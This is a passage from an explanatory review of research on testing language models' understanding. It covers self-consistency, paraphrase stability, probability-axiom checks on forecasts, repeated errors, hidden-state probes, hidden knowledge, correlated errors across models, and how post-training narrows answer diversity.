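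It therefore remains unclear whether these failures are unlike human ones. That matters less for the question of understanding, because the results do show that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could apply a concept. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a similar unevenness in GPT-4, which decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. Reasoning models do much better at such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the solution is.

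### When a model judges its own answers

A model that misuses a concept may have a stable but mistaken idea of it, like the person with the 5-8-5 haiku, or it may have no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each text to the model that wrote it and asked whether it was an example. If the model's answer matches what it was asked to write, it shows what researchers call generator-validator consistency.

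The incoherence score is the share of verdicts that conflict with the original request, again doubled so that 1 means chance. The paper gives a range of 0.02 to 0.64, but the lowest overall score it lists for a model is 0.03, for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o had the highest score, so its verdicts conflicted with the request for 32% of its own texts. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, no better than chance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 but got about half of the editing tasks wrong. The person with the 5-8-5 haiku would score 0, because they would approve of every bad haiku they wrote.

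A second procedure applies the same idea to any benchmark. When a model answers a question correctly, it writes five related questions and answers them. The same model then grades each answer, along with a version into which it has inserted a subtle mistake. On average, 31% of the grades were unexpected, or 0.62 after doubling. In the paper's example, a model correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins and then marks this answer wrong, which a model that reliably understood cousins would not do.

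Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, because a model can also approve its own mistakes. Their argument works for the undoubled figure, except when a model fails to insert a real mistake and then correctly approves the altered answer. In that case, the procedure counts a failure of understanding where there may be none.

The models also rank differently on the two tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst at recognising its own examples but had the lowest rate of unexpected grades. Gemini 2.0 had one of the better scores on the first test and the worst on the second. How consistent a model is apparently depends a good deal on the task, so neither score is a general measure of how coherent its concepts are.

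### The same question in other words

A smaller change is to reword a question but keep its meaning. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase questions or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, then checked whether it gave equivalent answers to both versions. Because the model wrote the second version itself, it is hard to attribute different answers to a reasonable difference in how it interpreted the two. They call agreement between the answers multisense consistency.

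When GPT-3.5 was asked in English who had won medals in Olympic downhill skiing, it gave the same answer to the original question and a paraphrase only 61.5% of the time. Asking the original question twice produced the same answer 88.9% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from the wording rather than random sampling. On a task with three possible answers (one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither), answers to the English and German versions agreed only 51.2% of the time. Poor translation explains little of this, since restricting the comparison to the best translations changed consistency by less than three percentage points.

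Accuracy can conceal such differences. If a model gets 60% right in each of two languages, the same questions might be right in both, or as few as a third of the correct answers might overlap. Accuracy does limit consistency in one way:

consistency ≤ 1 − |accuracy in one version − accuracy in the other|

Ohmer and colleagues regard the same wrong answer in two languages as better evidence of a shared meaning than two correct answers. A model could learn the right answer separately from German text and from English text, but it is less likely to have learned the same wrong answer twice. In their illustration, a model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both languages. GPT-3.5 was much less consistent when it was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that it had learned some answers separately in each language. The argument is weaker for the Marrakesh mistake because, like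 "Sydney" for Australia, it could come from association alone in both languages.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) ran a larger study of wording in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They tested 16 open models, which like GPT-3.5 are now very old, on eight sets of factual questions, changing only things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. They call the resulting disagreement prompt multiplicity. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, five of the six models in their main comparison changed their answers on 50% to 61% of the questions. The sixth, Llama 3 8B Instruct, changed its answers on 31%. Each model's overall accuracy hardly changed, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point or less in most cases.

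These models chose the option whose text had the highest average probability, without sampling, so repeating the same version of a question would have shown perfect agreement even though more than half of the answers depended on something irrelevant. However, the figures count a question as unstable if any two versions get different answers, so trying more versions can only raise them. The models also got only 28% to 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, and a model that is close to guessing can easily switch between options.

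Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether hallucination detectors respond to an answer's stability or its correctness. They classed an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the question had at least an 80% chance of getting the same answer. With ten versions, at least nine must agree. Four detectors, including one based on SelfCheckGPT and one based on the probability of the answer, gave significantly different average scores to stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, but to right and wrong answers in only 6 of 12.

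The paper concludes that detectors "detect consistency, not correctness", which slightly overstates the result, since six tests did find a difference. The pattern still matters for both alternatives and confidence, because the four detectors included measures of each. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, none of the four separated right answers from wrong ones, and most of the models' errors were stable. Letting a model look up documents made more of its answers both stable and correct, but it also made some stable errors unstable, because a reworded question often retrieved different documents.

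### Asking again with "I don't know"

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, use this instability to decide when a model should abstain. They ask a multiple-choice question once in its normal form and once with "I don't know" added at a random place among the options. They keep the model's answer if it is the same both times, and otherwise treat the model as not knowing.

Tests of the method used four small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. The models originally got about 40 of every 100 questions wrong. The method withheld about 29 of those 100 answers, 20 wrong and 9 right. It caught half of the errors but also withheld roughly one in six correct answers.

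The models hardly ever chose "I don't know". On one set of difficult questions, a Qwen model changed two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different option. The method separates answers that stay the same after a small change to the list of options from answers that don't. The half of the errors that stayed the same includes any wrong answer that the model strongly favors. Aravindan and Kejriwal did not report what happens when the second prompt only reorders the options. Ganesh and colleagues' results suggest that reordering might catch many of the same errors, in which case adding "I don't know" helps little.

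The study also compared the method with top-answer confidence, measured by the entropy of the model's output tokens. *Second Guess* reduced the combined number of errors and wrongly withheld answers by about 11 per 100 questions, while entropy reduced it by about 4. Part of this gap comes from the entropy rule's cut-off, which withheld only about 13 answers per 100. Of the withheld answers, 68% were wrong for *Second Guess* and 64% for entropy. *Second Guess* has a real advantage in maintaining that rate while withholding twice as many answers, but a fair test would let both methods withhold the same number.

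The gains were largest where models did badly. Llama improved by more than 25 points on a set where it got 32% right, and Qwen didn't improve on one where it got about 85% right. The models also answered without writing out any reasoning. Stronger models might therefore benefit only on questions that are hard for them.

### Logical checks without an answer key

A model should give the same answer when a question is reworded. Logic also restricts its answers to different but related questions, and an examiner can check these restrictions without knowing which answers are true. This is useful when nobody can mark the answers, either because the events lie in the future or because the model knows more than its examiners. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed such checks in 2023 for models with superhuman abilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka,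 Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) reports that this earlier work found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers even to questions and their negations.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. The two should add up to 1, so they cannot both be right. If the correct probability is p, the errors add up to

|0.7 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)| ≥ 0.2

whatever p is, so at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more. The check doesn't show which one. The event might really have a probability of 0.7, or 0.5, or 0.1.

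Passing the check shows little, because consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.3 is consistent, even if the event is nearly impossible. Inconsistent answers prove that there is an error somewhere, but only if the questions are related in the way the examiner thinks. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that a negated question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can nudge a model to agree with the questioner, and uses "Is it false that...?" to avoid this.

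Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a violation by how much a trader could be sure of winning from it. Imagine that the forecaster buys tickets at its own probabilities, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. A trader could sell it both for $1.20 and would always have to pay out exactly $1. Their version uses a more elaborate market, in which the guaranteed profit from probabilities p for an event and q for its negation is

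violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.7 and 0.5 this gives 0.043. For 0.5 and 0.6 it gives 0.010, the threshold at which they count a check as failed. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but that pair gives 0.057 because small differences matter more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

They applied ten checks to forecasts from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, using questions from prediction markets and questions based on news articles. They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

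| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains some of these correlations. The models' error rate on a general knowledge exam correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the combined checks were only slightly more informative than the exam. The conditional check did much better, but it was one of the best of ten checks, and there were few forecasters.

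Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% will pass several checks, including negation and paraphrase. By the rules they list, it passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Consistency is better evidence of understanding when no such simple strategy could have produced it. Passing many different checks at once is also harder without a consistent picture of the world.

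Making forecasts more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, such as incompatible forecasts for a question and its negation. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Training a model to be consistent could lead to the same problem.

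Some recent models still fail simple consistency checks. *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.29 when they came from the model's first token, and by 0.12 when the model stated them in words. The way researchers measure confidence therefore affects how consistent a model appears.

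Language models can also be inconsistent when one judgment implies another. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that a model might judge "a person breathing" plausible but "a dentist breathing" implausible. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that consistency on implications often fell as models grew, in all three model families tested.

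### Inferring something unstated

The best current models pass simple checks almost perfectly, so Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder one. In one of his items, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and some are careless, and a model has to judge from their records which kind a particular newspaper is. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation. The answers should satisfy

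P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

With the correct values for this item, the right-hand side is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. If a model's direct answer differs from the figure its other answers imply, at least one of its answers is wrong.

Potash tested seven models on 90 such items. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. He measured gaps mainly in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. On this scale, the average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. Nearly all the failures occurred when a model had to reason through something the prompt left unstated. When the prompt gave every number and asked for a straightforward calculation, every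 model was almost exact.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which helped separate unstable answers from contradictions that persisted across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should shrink them, but many of Gemini's stayed in the same direction, so asking again would only reproduce them. Models that wrote longer reasoning were no more consistent.

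Potash had calculated the correct probabilities, so he could compare the gaps with the models' errors. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the two answers' errors must add up to at least the gap between them. Even when the gap was at most 0.1, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near one half. Some of that error came from items that used words such as "usually", which a model could reasonably turn into different numbers.

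A large gap also doesn't show which answer to trust. On the items where Gemini contradicted itself badly, the figure implied by its other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, this was true only 28% of the time, and the direct answer was usually better. Someone without the correct probabilities would know that the model had made a mistake but would need other evidence to find it.

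## Repeated errors and knowledge that sampling misses

Sampling can overestimate what a model knows. If a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for Australia's capital, its samples agree perfectly and give no sign that the answer is wrong. Sampling can also underestimate knowledge, because a model might never answer "Canberra" in a thousand samples, yet rank it above every other city when a researcher adds it to the list of candidate answers.

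### Wrong answers that never vary

A repeated error is a wrong answer that a model gives in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's greedy answer to each question and sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a repeated error if an entailment model judged that all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as a varying error otherwise.

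The low temperature makes repeated errors more common. Suppose a model's answer depends on a single token, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would be "Sydney" only 3.5% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.94, and all 15 would be "Sydney" 40% of the time. Some repeated errors may therefore come from models that give the right answer a fair probability.

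Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, and therefore made up a growing share of all mistakes. The repeated errors may differ between model sizes. A larger model may learn some facts that a smaller one always gets wrong, and repeat one wrong answer on questions where the smaller one's answers vary.

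The team then measured how well several scores separate each type of error from correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
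| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's failure on repeated errors follows largely from its definition. If every repeated error has an entropy of zero, a correct answer can at best tie with it, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If 92% of correct answers also have an entropy of zero, the AUROC is 0.46. Farquhar and colleagues had excluded consistent mistakes from their claims for the method, so this result confirms a limit they stated.

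The result for answer probability is more informative, because that score could have distinguished a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 from a right one with 0.999. Its performance fell to 0.63 for Llama, and to 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the same questions, so answer probability helps little with the errors that agreement misses. The probes also weakened but stayed well above chance, so the models' internal states contain some information about these errors that their answers don't show.

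### Newer models and written reasoning

Recent models make repeated errors too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four sets on finance, three of them from professional exams. They asked each question in its original form and in groups of three variants, which reordered the options, reworded or translated the question, or changed it in another way. They scored the consistency of each group of answers from 0 to 1. About 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8, and 78% of those, or nearly half of all errors, were identical in every variant in the group.

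Consistency was still a useful sign of accuracy. By the paper's counts, highly consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and the rest 34% of the time. But 90% of all answers were highly consistent, so keeping only those would cut the error rate by a third and still leave most of the errors. Ganesh and colleagues point out that errors that change with the wording hide the model's uncertainty, while errors that persist spread the same misinformation to everyone who asks.

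Written reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. He drew eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would match:

collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ is the number of those equal to a. If five wrong answers include one value three times and another twice, the collision is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4.

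Turning reasoning on raised the average collision in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Collision also rose when only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes were counted, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. The increase therefore does not come only from reasoning leaving the harder problems unsolved.

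Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But resampling is less likely to expose the errors that remain, and answer probability may not expose them either. For the smaller model, more probable answers were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

### What internal states add

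As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these numbers, and it can do this from a single answer.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024) trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether a question would have high or low semantic entropy. Training the probes requires sampling answers but not marking them right or wrong. The probes predicted entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They did nearly as well using the hidden state from before the model began its answer, which shows that this state already contains information about how much the model's answers will vary in meaning.

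These probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness when the types of question were absent from training. For three small models, they scored 8 to 11 points higher in AUROC (on a scale of 100). Sampling ten answers still worked better. The probes also share a weakness with the entropy they predict, since a repeated "Sydney" would look safe even if the prediction were perfect.

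Probes trained on correctness may do better on such mistakes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia registers internally that this is false. They had models read right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA's misconception questions, and trained probes to tell the answers apart. Across four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy. For Qwen2 7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for the probe, 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for the model's own verdict.

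The comparison may be unfair to semantic entropy, which scores questions rather than individual answers and so may not separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The advantage over the model's verdict also disappeared on ordinary questions. On three other question sets, Qwen2 7B's verdicts had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as those of a classifier that used the model's hidden states.

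*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic about probes. In the paper's example, a model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, which helps it say correctly that he studied there but can also lead it to say that he was born there. The model is recalling something about Obama in both cases, so its internal states may look much the same.

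An error counted as associated if blocking the model's attention to the subject's name changed its answer probabilities by more than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 8,787 errors on about 12,300 simple factual prompts, and 16% of these errors were associated. Associated errors were most common for famous subjects.

| Score for Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
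| Probes on three kinds of internal state | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This is a serious problem for using probes to test understanding, because errors of association are the most important ones for such a test to catch.

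Their result seems to conflict with the high scores on TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers are also familiar associations. One difference is that Cheang and colleagues tested answers produced by the models, while Cho and colleagues used answers written by people. A probe might learn how a popular myth or a careful correction sounds, which would help only with the human-written answers. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes another internal signal for detecting errors that stay the same across samples. It uses gradients, which measure how strongly a model's computation responds to small changes.

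### Right answers that never appear

Some models rank a right answer first internally but almost never give it. To study this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge through the ranking of possible answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

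K depends on the score used to rank answers. It measures external knowledge if the score uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge if the score uses hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers, of which "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are correct.

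| Answer | Probability | Model's verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1. But K, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.08, so someone who used it to judge that answer alone would reject it.

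Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The questions were about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. Another model marked the answers, and the researchers added the correct answer from their database if it had not appeared. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's verdict, so models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

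On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure drops to 7.2% if the model must also give that answer a probability below 1%. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples may still be one the model would occasionally give. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing about 5% of the time.

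Luck could explain some of these cases. A random ranking puts the correct answer above n wrong ones with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 20% for four wrong answers and 1% for 99. The Volvo question had only four wrong answers, while questions about spouses and authors probably have many more. The other results are harder to explain by luck, since the probe had a higher average K for every model and question type.

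Hidden knowledge is of limited use if the model never generates the answer. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right, a majority vote over the 1,000 samples got 22.0%, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score got 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised the accuracy of choosing by probe score to 32.0%.

### Does a probe reveal knowledge or add its own?

The probe in *Inside-Out* multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results, a calculation too simple to determine who makes a bus. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions and made sure that these did not reveal the facts in the test. Because the weights are the same for every question, the difference between the probe's scores for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" must come from the model's hidden states.

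But those states contain much besides the fact itself. They may also reflect how famous a name is, whether an answer is of the right type, or how strongly the model associates it with the question. During training, a probe could learn which combination of these usually goes with a correct answer, and that combination would then come from the probe rather than the model. Comparing answers to the same question reduces this risk, because a probe can't succeed just by recognising easy questions. Some risk remains because fame and association also differ between answers.

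A probe that detects a general signal of truth should work on new types of question. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised these averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-trained models they tested. Their probes seem to detect a fairly general signal, but only after varied training has reduced their reliance on irrelevant features.

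Changing the hidden states tests more directly whether the model uses what a probe detects. Cho and colleagues shifted the hidden states of Qwen2 7B along the direction their probe had learned while the model answered questions. The model's error rate was 61% at one extreme and 52% at the other, while shifting the states in a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. The model's answers therefore depend partly on what the probe detects. But a nine-point change is small for a probe that separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly, so much of what the probe detects may have little influence on the model's answers.

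Probes are thus good evidence that hidden states contain information that could identify a right answer, but weaker evidence that the model can use that information, which understanding requires. Gekhman and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition ignores related facts, so a model could have a perfect K for France's capital without knowing that Paris is in France.

### Drawing out the answer without a probe

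Other experiments test for unexpressed knowledge by changing the model's input. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave the model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue, much as the first sound of a word can help a person remember it. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token made the models less accurate.

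The first token is also a hint. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions that needed the same type of answer, such as two cities, and gave the model the first token of each answer in turn. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned similarly low probabilities to the right and wrong starts. The four models they tested continued more confidently after the right start in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is modest evidence of recognition, and part of the improvement in accuracy probably came from the hint. Llama 3.1 8B also tended to continue its own wrong start more confidently than the right one, so it could rarely have found the answer on its own.

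The results also support looking at lower-ranked answers. Supplying the correct first token corrected about two-thirds of errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. Letting the model reason helped with many of the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 answers it gave after reasoning was right for 77% of the errors that supplying the first token had corrected.

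Larger models also fail to recall facts they have learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that precedes it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions correctly, two wordings in each direction.

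GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly. The reversal curse appeared again when models had to produce an answer, but they recognised the right answer among four options equally well in both directions. Asking one question repeatedly would therefore understate what these models have learned, and asking it another way could reveal more. This definition of knowing is closer to understanding than a ranking for one question.

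### Asking a second model

If one model always answers "Sydney", another may answer "Canberra". Tan and colleagues found some support for this remedy. Of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made repeated errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore showed the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores:

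combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with the weight λ that worked best on separate data.

Much of the benefit may come from using a second model with more knowledge. For answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B had 0.874, and the two combined had 0.879. When the second model was Qwen 2.5 72B, the best weight on it was 1, which meant ignoring the first model's states. But a smaller second model also helped. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than the original on its own, yet combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.845, so the two models must have contributed different information.

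Other work suggests that errors overlap much more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

These figures leave out the questions that the second model gets right, so they don't contradict Tan and colleagues' figures. Suppose one model makes 100 repeated errors and a second model answers 80 of those questions correctly. If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first to 10 of the other 20, it shares 10% of the first model's errors, but the two agree on half the questions they both get wrong. Open questions also allow more wrong answers than multiple-choice ones, so two models are less likely to give the same one.

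The overlap may be larger between the best models. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items and expected about 45 shared errors if the models failed independently. They found 282, and both models were highly consistent on 159 of these. If the two models made about the same number of errors, each made roughly 440, and nearly two-thirds of those were shared. The items were variants of at most 800 questions, so a few difficult questions could account for many of the shared errors. A mistake in an answer key would also look like a shared error.

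Checking one model's answers against another's helps much less when the two models share many errors. Suppose 90% of a model's consistent answers are right, and a second model confirms 95% of the right ones. If the second model also repeats 10% of the errors, an answer that both models give is right 99% of the time. If it repeats 65% of them, the shared answer is right 93% of the time, only a little better than the first model's 90%.

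Models can choose the same answers to questions about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, such as a made-up principle of physics, and mark one of the four options as correct. When the models answered one another's questions, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The figure rose to 86% when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw that paragraph.

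These answers had no basis in fact, so the models must have picked up clues in the questions or learned similar patterns for how such an answer should sound. Simple clues explain only part of the agreement. The longest option was often the one marked correct, but always choosing it would have scored lower than the models did, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they guessed. The models are now old, but the result shows how a second model could confirm a fabrication just because it rates the same answer as plausible. The models recognised inventions more often when Zhou and colleagues asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept than when "the concept does not exist" was offered as a fifth option.

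## Using agreement in training and oversight

Developers can reward a model for agreeing with itself, and people who oversee models can use agreement to decide which answers to check. Both uses depend on agreement being a sign of correctness, and training can weaken that connection.

### How post-training narrows a model's answers

Post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, tends to make its replies to the same prompt more alike. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compares base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families with their instruction-trained versions. Every model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and other features. The entropy of these labels, a measure of how varied the stories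 were, rose with model size among base models but fell among instruction-trained ones. Asking for several different stories at once increased the variety but didn't close the gap between the two kinds of model.

Springer and colleagues think this happens because the example answers in post-training cover a narrow range of meanings, and larger models imitate them more closely. In their training runs, models that fitted the examples better, or saw more of them, wrote less varied text.

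Answers to factual questions can also become less varied. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions and counted how often all ten fell into one group. For Qwen3 14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-trained one. The figure was 5.5% for an instruction-trained Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral one, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model and how its developers trained it.

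The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction. When Liu grouped answers by the pairs of letters they share, all ten fell into one group on 40% of a larger set of 790 questions. Grouping by a sentence encoder gave 79%, but such encoders can rate contradictory answers as nearly identical. Liu also blames the stage of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, based on a rise from three questions to eight out of 200.

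Post-training can narrow a model's answers without adding knowledge. Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6, "Sydney" with 0.3 and "Melbourne" with 0.1, and post-training has the same effect as cutting the temperature to a third. The probabilities become 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004, and the chance that all ten samples are "Canberra" rises from 0.6% to about 30%. If the base model had preferred "Sydney" by the same margin, all ten samples would be wrong just as often.

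### The same spread with different meanings

Base models are often well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes a reason. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning across questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability. Training on prediction should therefore remove the error, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. Training that rewards preferred or correct answers doesn't remove the error in this way, and a model that reasons before answering usually can't predict which answer it will reach.

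Results from more than 650 tests, with 50 samples per question, mostly fitted this account. Instruction-trained models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned through school arithmetic were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a small share of the samples. An answer given in 50% of samples can therefore be almost certainly right for one model and doubtful for another.

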